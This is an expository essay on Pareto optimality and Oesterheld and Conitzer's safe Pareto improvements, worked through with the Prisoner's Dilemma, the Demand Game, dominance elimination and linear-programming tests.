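Oesterheld and Conitzer give the Prisoner's Dilemma these payoffs:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With C for Cooperate and D for Defect, the four outcomes make six pairs:

| Pair | Player 1 prefers | Player 2 prefers | Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
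| (C, C) and (D, D) | (C, C), 3 to 2 | (C, C), 3 to 2 | (C, C) on (D, D) |
| (C, C) and (C, D) | (C, C), 3 to 1 | (C, D), 4 to 3 | neither |
| (C, C) and (D, C) | (D, C), 4 to 3 | (C, C), 3 to 1 | neither |
| (C, D) and (D, C) | (D, C), 4 to 1 | (C, D), 4 to 1 | neither |
| (C, D) and (D, D) | (D, D), 2 to 1 | (C, D), 4 to 2 | neither |
| (D, C) and (D, D) | (D, C), 4 to 2 | (D, D), 2 to 1 | neither |

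A payoff profile y is Pareto-optimal relative to a set S if S contains no strict Pareto improvement on y. When S consists of the four profiles in the table, every outcome except (D, D) is Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one player gets 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

A move to a Pareto-optimal outcome is not always a Pareto improvement, even when the starting outcome is not Pareto-optimal. If the players go from (D, D) to (C, D), they reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, but player 1's payoff drops from 2 to 1. The parliaments therefore could not be sure that neither country loses if they knew only that the new outcome was Pareto-optimal.

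### Two kinds of dominance

Economists also say that (C, C) "Pareto-dominates" (D, D), which invites confusion with dominance between actions. An action aᵢ strictly dominates another action aᵢ′ of the same player if

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) for every a₋ᵢ.

Strict dominance compares one player's payoffs from two actions while the other players' actions stay fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Defect strictly dominates Cooperate because it gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. Pareto dominance compares every player's payoffs at two outcomes, which may differ in any number of actions. Moving from (D, D) to (C, C) requires both players to change their actions, so neither can bring about the improvement alone. (C, C) therefore Pareto dominates (D, D) even though Defect strictly dominates Cooperate. Similarly, in the Demand Game, DM strictly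 dominates DL, but (DL, DL) is better for both countries than (DM, DM).

The same conflict underlies a theorem in the theory of collective choice. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proves that no method of ranking social states can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over some matter of their own. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why. Suppose each player has the final say over their own action. Player 1 can then insist that (D, D) ranks above (C, D), and player 2 that (C, D) ranks above (C, C). But both players prefer (C, C) to (D, D), so the ranking is circular. One way to avoid this is to let people give up their final say in a binding contract, as the two parliaments do when they issue their instructions.

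### Totals and fairness

A strict Pareto improvement always raises the sum of the players' payoffs, but a change can raise the sum without being a Pareto improvement. Going from (D, D) to (C, D) raises it from 4 to 5 but makes player 1 worse off. Unlike the Pareto ranking, the sum also depends on the arbitrary unit chosen for each player's payoffs. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by 10, the outcome with the highest sum changes from (C, C) to (C, D), which then has a sum of 41, compared with 33 for (C, C).

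Economists adopted the criterion largely for this reason. As Sen recounts, welfare economics long followed Jeremy Bentham in judging a society by its total utility. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing different people's utilities had no scientific basis, and from the 1940s a "new welfare economics" used only Pareto comparisons. Sen thinks the critics should have objected that a total ignores how utility is distributed. Instead they rejected all comparisons between people, which are needed to discuss distribution.

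Fairness is separate from Pareto-optimality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, (D, D) treats the players equally but is not Pareto-optimal, while (C, D) is Pareto-optimal but very unequal. If outcomes can be lotteries, two arrangements can have the same payoff profile and still differ in fairness. The coin toss for the desert and mutual restraint both give each country 1 on average, so each is a (weak) Pareto improvement on the other. But after the coin toss, one country has the desert and the other has nothing.

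The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes a puzzle about such cases. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that giving one of two people a payoff of 1 and the other 0 seems less fair than tossing a coin for the 1. John Broome added that it seems better still to toss a coin between 1 for both and 0 for both, because the two people then have equal chances and equal payoffs. Both lotteries have the expected payoff profile (1/2, 1/2), so comparing expected payoffs cannot distinguish them.

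### Optimal compared with what?

Whether a profile is Pareto-optimal depends on the set S. War is Pareto-optimal relative to a set that contains only war. For a less trivial case, take the concert game and suppose that the players would enjoy going separately if each heard their own favourite composer:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 |
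| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Relative to the four cells, (1.2, 1.2) is Pareto-optimal because no other cell is a Pareto improvement on it. Player 2 would lose by moving to (2, 1), player 1 would lose by moving to (1, 2), and both would lose by moving to (0, 0). But (1.2, 1.2) is not Pareto-optimal relative to C(Γ), which includes lotteries over the cells, because the coin toss between (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives each player 1.5 on average. The players can also improve slightly on (1.2, 1.2) by randomising separately. If each goes to their favourite concert with probability 5/6, each gets 1.25 on average.

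In a large game it may be hard to spot such a lottery, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that linear programming can settle whether one exists. A linear program is a problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are themselves linear, and computers can solve even large ones efficiently. To test a feasible profile y, let pₐ be the probability of outcome a, and choose these probabilities to

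- maximise Σᵢ (Σₐ pₐuᵢ(a) − yᵢ)
- subject to Σₐ pₐuᵢ(a) ≥ yᵢ for every player i, Σₐ pₐ = 1, and pₐ ≥ 0 for every outcome a.

The constraints require the lottery to be a Pareto improvement on y, and the objective is the players' total gain. If the maximum gain is 0, no lottery gives anyone more without giving someone else less, so y is Pareto-optimal in C(Γ). If the maximum gain is positive, the solution is a lottery that improves on y.

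For y = (1.2, 1.2), let p and q be the probabilities of both going to Bach and both going to Stravinsky, r the probability that each goes to their own favourite, and s the probability of the (0, 0) cell. The program is then to

- maximise 3p + 3q + 2.4r − 2.4
- subject to 2p + q + 1.2r ≥ 1.2, p + 2q + 1.2r ≥ 1.2, p + q + r + s = 1, and no negative probabilities.

The payoffs in a cell add up to at most 3, so the objective cannot exceed 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. It reaches 0.6 only if r = s = 0, so the players always go to the same concert. Then q = 1 − p, and the two constraints become 1 + p ≥ 1.2 and 2 − p ≥ 1.2, so p can range from 0.2 to 0.8. The maximum is therefore 0.6, so (1.2, 1.2) fails the test.

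The coin toss, with p = 0.5, is only one of the solutions. At p = 0.2 the payoffs are (1.2, 1.8) and player 2 gets the whole gain, while at p = 0.8 player 1 gets it. The program adds the two players' payoffs only to detect whether anyone can gain. Using any other positive weights for the players might change which lottery it returns, but not whether it finds y to be Pareto-optimal.

When lotteries are allowed, whether an outcome is Pareto-optimal depends on more than how each player ranks the cells. If we replace 1.2 with 1.6 for both players, each still ranks the four cells in the same order, but going separately now gives each player more than the coin toss does. No lottery can give both players at least 1.6 and one of them more, because the total would have to exceed 3.2, the highest total in the table. The profile (1.6, 1.6) is therefore Pareto-optimal in C(Γ), although (1.2, 1.2) was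 not.

### How the gains are divided

Sen wrote that the Pareto criterion "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues". John Q (2015), in *The most misleading definition in economics*, points out that an allocation can be Pareto-optimal even if one person has all the wealth and everyone else has barely enough to survive, because helping the others would mean taking something from the rich person. There are infinitely many Pareto-optimal allocations, some equal and some extremely unequal, although the word "optimal" suggests a single best one.

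This is a good reason not to treat Pareto optimality as a sign that things are going well. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* quotes an encyclopedia entry by Sean Ingham, who writes that economists typically regard Pareto optimality as an indisputable requirement for good policies, though few would claim that it is enough to make a policy good.

The objection has less force against Pareto improvements. Suppose the concert-goers could choose only between (1.2, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.8). Rejecting the second because it is unequal leaves player 2 worse off by 0.6 without making player 1 better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this argument against egalitarianism the levelling-down objection. A player's payoff is supposed to include everything that matters to that player. If player 1 loses something in the second case, perhaps because player 2 will be stronger in their next dispute, player 1's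 payoff there should be below 1.2, and the change is not a Pareto improvement. If (1.5, 1.5) were also available, player 1 could reasonably refuse (1.2, 1.8) in the hope of getting it, and the players would then have to agree on one improvement among several.

### People outside the game

A change can be better for every player and still be terrible for people outside the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the desert as sparsely populated, but the table includes no payoffs for the people who live there. Similarly, suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two firms, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Mutual cooperation is a strict Pareto improvement for the firms, but their customers pay more.

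The obvious remedy is to add the missing people as players, which is possible even if they have no choice to make. Suppose the customers are a third player with a single action, and their payoff is 0 when both firms keep prices high and 5 when both cut them. The payoffs for the two profiles become (3, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 5), so neither profile is a Pareto improvement on the other. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, note that the economist James Buchanan similarly avoided the problem by treating the entire political community as parties to a constitutional agreement, which left no outsiders who could be harmed.

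A drawback of the criterion is that it ranks fewer pairs of outcomes as the number of players grows. If each player is equally likely to prefer either of two outcomes, independently of the others, then n players all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two players and 1/512 for ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem in public policy, where most changes hurt somebody and so can't be ranked by the Pareto principle.

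In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend the Pareto criterion with compensation tests. Kaldor's test approves a change if those who gain could compensate those who lose, whether or not they do. Under plausible ways of calculating the compensation, such a test can rank A above B and also B above A. It is also unclear why the test should matter morally. If the winners pay, everyone gains and the ordinary Pareto criterion is enough. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, even though they could have been compensated. Buchanan insisted on actual payment and consent, partly because he thought no outside expert could know what people would accept. For a dispute between two countries, it seems better to include everyone with a serious stake and accept that the Pareto criterion often won't rank the outcomes.

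### Where the comparison starts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can make a strict Pareto improvement from (D, D) but not from (C, D). If they start at (C, D), player 2 can veto every alternative and keep a payoff of 4 while player 1 gets 1. Munger and Vanberg report that critics raise a political version of this problem against Buchanan's demand for unanimous consent to constitutional change. These critics object that the status quo needs less support than any alternative, so people who like it can impose it on everyone else.

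Munger and Vanberg concede that this is a serious challenge. They reply that anyone who wants to override the veto needs a measure of an arrangement's legitimacy that doesn't depend on agreement, and they think finding one is just as hard. We can also use the status quo as a starting point without approving of it, because any change has to start from where people are.

A safe Pareto improvement is measured against the default, which may be unjust. If Aliceland would have got the whole desert because Bobbesia feared a war, it also gets the whole desert under the parliaments' proposal. This will not satisfy someone who thinks Bobbesia has the better claim. But Bobbesia would have lost the desert without the proposal too, and going to war more often is unlikely to remedy that injustice.

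### Agreement for different reasons

Mongin (2017) objects to the Pareto principle on different grounds, arguing that society should not feel bound by "spurious unanimity", in which people prefer the same option for different reasons. The two countries that let a horse race decide who gets the desert are an example. Each expected 1.8 from the race and 1 from a fair coin, so by their own estimates the race is a strict Pareto improvement on the coin. But they agree on the race only because each is confident in its own horse, and at least one of them is badly wrong.

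One could reply that the countries are entitled to act on their own beliefs and accept the consequences. A more cautious reply is to rely on Pareto comparisons only when they don't depend on anyone's forecast. For example, both countries prefer a clash of leaders to a war, whatever they believe about horses or about what Alice and Bob are likely to do.

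## Comparing two games when play is uncertain

The parliaments cannot directly choose a clash of leaders over a war. They choose which game their commissions will play, and each game can end in several ways. Switching to a game with higher payoffs in every cell may therefore leave no player better off.

### Higher payoffs, worse results

Suppose two players face this game:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | Cooperate | Defect |
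|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating gives a player 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. It therefore strictly dominates defecting, so both players cooperate and get 3. Adding 2 to every defector's payoff changes (1, 2) to (1, 4), (2, 1) to (4, 1) and (0, 0) to (2, 2), and leaves (3, 3) unchanged. Neither player gets less in any cell, but the game is now the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Both players therefore defect and get 2 instead of 3.

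One can think of the first game as a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 2 for defecting, and of the change as the repeal of that fine. Repeal hurts the players only because it changes how they play. Introducing the fine lowers payoffs in three of the four cells but makes both players better off, because both then cooperate and neither pays it.

The Demand Game has a similar problem. Suppose that the two countries find a way to make war less destructive, so that each gets a payoff of −1 from war instead of −3. If Bobbesia demands the desert with probability q, Aliceland now expects −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q from DM and 1 − q from RM. These are equal at q = 1/2, so in the mixed equilibrium each country demands the desert half the time, up from a quarter. The probability of war rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and each country's expected payoff falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

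More generally, if war gives each country a payoff of −w, with w between 0 and 5, each country demands with probability 1/(1 + w) in the mixed equilibrium and gets an average payoff of w/(1 + w). Both countries therefore do worse on average when war is milder, and as w approaches 0 they fight almost every time.

But the countries may play differently. If they reach (DM, RM) with or without the change, they never fight, so a milder war makes no difference. If both demand either way, each gets −1 instead of −3. So the same change to the table can hurt both countries, help both or do nothing, depending on how they resolve the equilibrium selection problem.

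### Comparing best or worst equilibria

Researchers often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the players will reach a particular equilibrium. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives several examples, including two well-known measures of how much total payoff players lose by acting separately. The price of anarchy measures this loss in the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability measures it in the best. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) mention similar comparisons in mechanism design, the study of how to choose the rules of a game, such as an auction, to produce good outcomes.

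We can apply both comparisons to the parliaments' proposal. In the Demand Game, the best equilibria give the countries a total of 2, and the mixed equilibrium gives them 3/2. Under the proposal, the commissions act on the same numbers as before, so the game again has two pure equilibria and a mixed one in which each side demands with probability 1/4. The pure equilibria still give a total of 2. The mixed one now also gives a total of 2, or 1 for each country, because a clash of leaders replaces war.

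The proposal adds nothing to the total when the games are compared by their best equilibrium, and 1/2 when they are compared by their worst. Neither comparison gives much weight to the case the parliaments fear most, in which each commission confidently expects the other to give way, because war is not an equilibrium and occurs only one time in sixteen in the mixed equilibrium. Neither parliament can tell from a total whether its own country will gain, either.

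### Comparing expected payoffs

If the parliaments could assign probabilities to what Alice and Bob will do, they could compare expected payoffs instead. For example, if both parliaments expect the mixed equilibrium, each has an expected payoff of 3/4 by default and 1 from tossing a coin for the desert, so both would accept the coin toss.

This works only if their forecasts are compatible. Let e₁ and e₂ be the payoffs that the two countries expect from the default. No lottery over the outcomes gives them more than 2 in total, so they can find a deal acceptable to both only if e₁ + e₂ ≤ 2. If each country expects its favourite equilibrium, then e₁ + e₂ = 4, and no feasible payoff profile gives both at least what they expect.

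Much less optimism is enough to prevent a deal on the coin. Suppose each country sees a 10% chance of war and thinks that, if there is no war, it will get the desert with probability b and yield it otherwise. It then expects 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 2b = 1.8b − 0.3, which is more than the 1 it expects from the coin if b is above about 0.72. So if each country is 75% sure of getting the desert if there is no war, both will reject the coin despite the risk of war.

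The problem can persist even when the players could get a much higher total payoff than in any equilibrium. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each has a favourite equilibrium in which it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Other outcomes in the table have a total of 7, which is too little to give each country 5, so if both expect 5, they cannot agree on any single profile. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in the extended version of *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, consider such an agreement very reasonable when one profile is better for each player than that player's own best equilibrium. Disputes like this one have no such profile.

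*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who hold probabilistic beliefs and shows that optimism on both sides can itself cause the failure to coordinate. In their original paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that the parliaments have no probabilities to work with. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the odds. The assumption suits the story because a parliament delegates the decision when it is unable or unwilling to analyse the game itself.

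### The definition

Without probabilities, the parliaments can still ask for a change that neither country could regret, however the default would have gone. To define this, write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would reach if they played the game Γ. The original players don't know this outcome, so Oesterheld and Conitzer model it as a random variable. A subset game Γˢ = (Aˢ, uˢ) of Γ = (A, u) lets the representatives choose from some or all of the original actions and may assign new payoffs to the outcomes. The definition is then:

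Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The inequality must hold for every player. The SPI is strict if, in addition, uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) > uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with positive probability for at least one player i.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case. Suppose the players instruct their representatives to choose only Cooperate. Then Π(Γˢ) is certain to be mutual cooperation. If we are also certain that both representatives would have defected in the original game, the restriction is a strict SPI, because the payoffs are (3, 3) instead of (2, 2).

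In the Demand Game the parliaments cannot predict either side of the inequality. There are four armed outcomes that the default might produce and four unarmed outcomes that the proposal might produce, which makes sixteen combinations. Eight of them are Pareto improvements:

| Default outcome | Countries' payoffs | Unarmed outcomes at least as good for both |
|---|---|---|
| (DM, DM) | −3, −3 | all four |
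| (DM, RM) | 2, 0 | (DL, RL) |
| (RM, DM) | 0, 2 | (RL, DL) |
| (RM, RM) | 1, 1 | (RL, RL) and (DL, DL) |

The proposal is an SPI only if the other eight combinations are impossible. For instance, if Alice would have won the desert in the original game but gives way to Bob in the new one, Aliceland gets 0 instead of 2. So the parliaments have to know how play of one game relates to play of the other, not just which outcomes each game can have. If the commissions are sure to choose DL exactly where they would have chosen DM, only four combinations are left, and all four are in the table. Whether the parliaments can be sure of that depends on assumptions about how representatives play similar games, which the next section examines.

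The commissions play only one of the two games, so nobody can check the comparison by observation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore describe Π as an unknown policy, a function that assigns an outcome to every game the players might face. "With certainty" then means that the inequality holds for every policy that satisfies the assumptions. Checking this does not require assigning probabilities to policies.

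Definitions of a strict SPI vary more. The original definition requires a positive probability of a gain, so the parliaments' proposal is strict if war has some chance of happening by default. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* requires only that a gain be possible under the assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper requires a gain in every case. The proposal is not strict by that standard, since it changes nothing for countries that would have avoided war anyway.

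### Dominance without probabilities

The definition applies an old principle from decision theory. When someone has to choose between two options under uncertainty, one option dominates the other if it is at least as good for that person in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Oesterheld and Conitzer call dominance the only widely accepted ground for choosing without probabilities for the states.

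Here the options are games, and a state specifies how the commissions would play each of them. Suppose the commissions would play the two games alike, so that there are four states. Aliceland's payoffs are as follows, with the average payoff given for the coin toss:

| Aliceland's payoff if the default would be | (DM, DM) | (DM, RM) | (RM, DM) | (RM, RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | −3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
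| **Parliaments' proposal** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Coin toss for the desert** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The proposal dominates making no change for both Aliceland and Bobbesia. The coin toss does not, because it lowers Aliceland's payoff by 1 in the second state and Bobbesia's by 1 in the third. Neither the proposal nor the coin toss dominates the other, so a parliament choosing between them would need some idea of how likely each state is.

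Comparing the two Prisoner's Dilemmas, with and without the fine, cell by cell does not give a valid dominance argument for repealing the fine. Repeal is at least as good for each player in all four combinations of actions, but dominance is a reliable guide only when choosing an option does not change the state. These combinations can't serve as the states because the players' actions depend on whether there is a fine. The states can instead specify how Alice and Bob would play each of the two games, since that doesn't depend on which game the parliaments pick.

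If the proposal dominates, each country also expects to gain from it under its own forecast, however wrong that forecast is. Suppose each country sees a 10% chance of war and is otherwise sure of getting the desert. Each expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.5 by default and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 = 1.9 under the proposal. These forecasts of 1.9 cannot both be right, since they add up to 3.8 and the countries will get at most 2 between them, but each country is still correct that the proposal is no worse for it than the default. Their agreement on the horse race, by contrast, depended on forecasts that could not both be right. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue in their paper on the applicability of SPIs that each player can carry over its beliefs about the original game to the new one, where every outcome is at least as good as its counterpart.

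### Steering and judging

This definition uses two sets of payoffs. The representatives choose their actions according to uˢ, while the original payoffs u determine whether the result is good for the players who sent them. In the parliaments' proposal, the two differ only in the cell for a clash of leaders, which each commission counts as −3 when it decides what to do, although each country values it at 1.

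The proposal needs both u and uˢ. If we judged it by uˢ, it would be no improvement, because it would replace a war worth −3 with a clash worth −3. If the commissions acted on u, the proposal would be no different from disarmament alone, which can leave a country worse off.

The idea of giving a representative different preferences from one's own is older than SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace it to Amartya Sen in 1974 and to Werner Raub, who developed it in 1990. In Raub's example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each instruct a representative to prefer cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. The representatives might then act on these payoffs:

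| Representative 1 (rows) / Representative 2 (columns) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium. Mutual defection is one too, but both representatives prefer mutual cooperation, so the players have good reason to expect it, though they can't be certain. If the representatives failed to coordinate and reached (Cooperate, Defect), player 1 would get 1 by the original payoffs, less than the 2 from mutual defection. We would therefore have to assume that the representatives coordinate to call Raub's instruction an SPI, but the instruction that allows only Cooperate does not need that assumption.

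Using one set of payoffs to guide play and another to evaluate the outcome is hard in practice, because Bob's side must be convinced that Alice really will treat a harmless clash as a disaster. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this seems to require a clear view of how a representative makes decisions, which may be impossible to get if the people deciding are the ones with a stake in the result. They therefore study arrangements in which the players act on their true payoffs.

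The comparison can also use the preferences of someone who isn't a player. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play. The principal might be a friend of one of the players, or a company that designs an auction and cares about its profit. If a change of game is certain to give an outcome the principal considers at least as good, they call the change a "safe improvement" rather than a "safe Pareto improvement".

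### One scale for each player

The zero point and unit of a player's payoffs are arbitrary within a single game, but they must be the same in both games when we compare two. If we double Bobbesia's payoffs in the armed corner of the Demand Game and add 7, war is worth 1 to Bobbesia, yielding the desert 7, mutual restraint 9 and winning the desert 11. Every payoff is higher, but nothing has changed for Bobbesia. If we treated the new table as a different game and compared it with the original, we would mistake the change of scale for an improvement.

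Oesterheld and Conitzer's original setting avoids this problem, because a subset game has no outcomes that the original game lacks. The countries already have a payoff for a clash of leaders, so the parliaments can look it up in the table of the Demand Game. When the two games have different outcomes, one has to assume that their payoffs are comparable. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* does this by assuming that each player is the same person or company in every game, with one utility function that covers the outcomes of all the games.

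To compare two games whose outcomes are all certain, each player only needs to be able to rank the outcomes of both games in one list. If some outcomes are lotteries, such as a coin toss for the desert, each player's payoffs in the two games must also share a scale that permits averaging.

### When the representatives randomise

So far the uncertainty has been about what Alice and Bob would decide. The meaning of "with certainty" is less clear if they decide by drawing cards. Suppose they would play the mixed equilibrium in either game, each demanding the desert with probability 1/4, and that their draws in one game are independent of those in the other. They then treat the two games alike in every respect they control, but the outcomes need not match. Alice might draw the card for DM in the original game but the card for RL in the new one.

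Mismatches would be common. By default, the countries' payoffs are (−3, −3) with probability 1/16, (2, 0) and (0, 2) with probability 3/16 each, and (1, 1) with probability 9/16. Under the proposal they are (2, 0) and (0, 2) with probability 3/16 each and (1, 1) with probability 10/16. If the two draws are independent, the probability that the new outcome is a Pareto improvement on the default outcome is

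1/16 × 1 + 3/16 × 3/16 + 3/16 × 3/16 + 9/16 × 10/16 = 31/64.

So slightly more than half the time, one country would do worse than with the other draw. Read literally, the definition is not satisfied, even though each country's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by supposing that the randomisation happens in advance. Each representative looks up what to do in a book with one page for every type of game, and games that differ only in their labels and payoff scales share a page. Any random draws were made when the book was printed, so if Alice would have played DM in the original game, she plays DL in the new one. The outcomes then match exactly, and the definition applies unchanged. This shows that an SPI is compatible with random play, but it assumes that Alice randomises in advance. If she randomises only after reading her instructions, there may be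 no fact about what she would have played under different ones.

One can also compare lotteries instead of single outcomes. In the 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their language for relating the outcomes of two games cannot express mixed play, and that to include it one would have to list each relevant mixed strategy as an action of its own. They consider this cumbersome, but for one strategy it is manageable. Let "mix" mean demanding with probability 1/4. The countries' expected payoffs are then:

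| Aliceland's strategy, Bobbesia's strategy | Original game | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| mix, mix | 3/4, 3/4 | 1, 1 |
| mix, always demand | −3/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 7/4 |
| mix, never demand | 5/4, 3/4 | 5/4, 3/4 |

If the commissions are certain to choose corresponding strategies in the two games, both countries are certain to get a lottery at least as good as the one they would have had, but they lose the guarantee about how the lottery turns out. In this example, the only difference is that a 1/16 chance of −3 has become a 1/16 chance of 1. Each country is at least as likely as before to reach any given payoff level, so the new lottery is better even for someone who doubts that payoffs can be averaged.

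Other SPIs do rely on averaging. For the seaway dispute, Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a token game, in which the countries announce moves after committing to translate the result into actions. In one case where both countries would have got 2 by default, they instead enter a lottery with an expected payoff of 3.2 for each. Both get 2 with probability 0.2; otherwise one gets 8 and the other −1, with equal chances. Each country therefore has a 40% chance of getting −1 where it would have had 2. According to the extended version of the paper, token games that use such lotteries deliver their payoffs only in expectation, while those that translate each result into a single outcome deliver them exactly. A country whose preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms should still prefer the lottery, but a government that has to explain the −1 to its voters may not consider it safe.

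### The price of safety

Requiring a guarantee sometimes rules out changes that would make everyone better off on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this example:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | c | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c** | 3, 3 | −100, 10 | −100, 10 |
| **b** | 10, −100 | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **a** | 10, −100 | 4, 0 | −5, −5 |

Action c is strictly dominated for both players, so by default their representatives choose between a and b. They face much the same dilemma as Alice and Bob. Suppose that the representatives always coordinate, reaching (a, b) half the time and (b, a) half the time. Each player then gets 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2 on average. If the players bound their representatives to play (c, c), each would get 3 for certain.

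This change is not safe, because whoever would have got 4 loses 1. No other change to how the representatives play is safe and also brings a gain. This follows from the weighted sum 5u₁ + u₂, which equals 20 at (a, b), 18 at (c, c) and less in every other cell, so no lottery over the cells can exceed 20. A strict Pareto improvement on (4, 0) would have to exceed 20, so there is none. By symmetry, there is none on (0, 4) either. An SPI must therefore leave both players with exactly what they would have had, and the average stays at 2.

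The players lose less by insisting on safety if the representatives sometimes fail to coordinate. Suppose (a, b) and (b, a) each have probability p, and the players can arrange to replace every other default outcome with (c, c). Each player then gets 4p + 3(1 − 2p) = 3 − 2p on average, which is 2p less than from always playing (c, c). In the mixed equilibrium, where each representative plays a with probability 3/8, p is 15/64. The default is then worth 0.625 to each player, the safe change about 2.53, and the unsafe change to always playing (c, c) 3, so insisting on safety loses about a fifth of the possible gain. In the Demand Game, it would lose nothing if the default were the mixed equilibrium, since the parliaments' proposal and the coin toss are both worth 1 to each country.

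Players can avoid this loss by choosing (c, c) only if they share a forecast. If both believe that (a, b) and (b, a) are equally likely, they should probably choose (c, c) even though it isn't safe. But if each expects to be the one who gets 4, neither will accept 3, so they couldn't get the better average even if they gave up on safety.

Payments between the players can also make an agreement safe without lowering their average payoffs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in their paper on applicability, let players commit to transfer utility to each other. Suppose that wherever the default would have been (a, b), the players play (c, c) and player 2 pays player 1 a transfer of 1. The payoffs are then (4, 2) instead of (4, 0). With the reverse payment in the other case, neither player ever does worse than under the default, and each gets 3 on average, as much as from the unsafe agreement. This requires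 something the players can transfer, such as money, that is worth as much to the recipient as to the payer.

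## When two games should be played alike

To know that their proposal is safe, the parliaments have to rely on assumptions about how representatives play similar games. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions, which nearly all later work on SPIs shares. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action does not affect how they play the rest of the game. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if neither game contains strictly dominated actions and the games differ only in their action names and payoff scales.

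### Removing dominated actions

In the Demand Game, Aliceland gets these payoffs against each of Bobbesia's actions:

| Aliceland's action | Against DM | Against RM | Against DL | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** | −3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **RM** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **DL** | −5 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| **RL** | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1 |

DM has a higher payoff than DL and RL in every column, so it strictly dominates both, and by the first assumption Alice plays neither. Removing Aliceland's DL reduces the game from sixteen outcomes to twelve, and removing its RL leaves eight. Bobbesia's payoffs follow the same pattern, so removing its two unarmed actions leaves six outcomes and then four. Each side now has only DM and RM. DM is better against RM, and RM is better against DM, so neither dominates the other and the elimination stops. The remaining four outcomes make up the reduced game.

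In other games an action becomes dominated only after another has gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer give this example:

| Player 1 (rows) / Player 2 (columns) | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R for player 1, who gets 1 instead of 0 against C and 5 instead of 4 against F. Neither of player 2's actions dominates the other at first, because C is better against T and F is better against R. Once R is removed, C strictly dominates F, and only (T, C) remains. Player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2, although (R, F) would have given each of them 4.

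This second round requires player 2's representative to be sure that player 1's representative will not play R, as well as to have good sense about its own payoffs. A third round would require player 1's representative to be sure that player 2's was sure of this, and so on. The assumption allows any number of rounds, so it requires the representatives to have a lot of confidence in each other.

The assumption requires that representatives avoid dominated actions and that the presence of those actions not affect how they choose among the rest. Alice would violate it if she never played DL but favoured whichever action dominated the most others, since removing DL could then change her choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that game theorists commonly remove strictly dominated actions and have rarely questioned the practice. Nash equilibrium also implies part of the assumption, since no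 equilibrium uses an action that this procedure removes.

### Does the order matter?

The order in which we remove strictly dominated actions does not affect the final reduced game, and the assumption would be useless if it did. Suppose that action b strictly dominates action a, and we remove some action other than a. If b remains, it still gives a higher payoff than a against everything the other players have left. If we removed b, some action c strictly dominates b, and therefore also a. Either way, a remains strictly dominated until we remove it.

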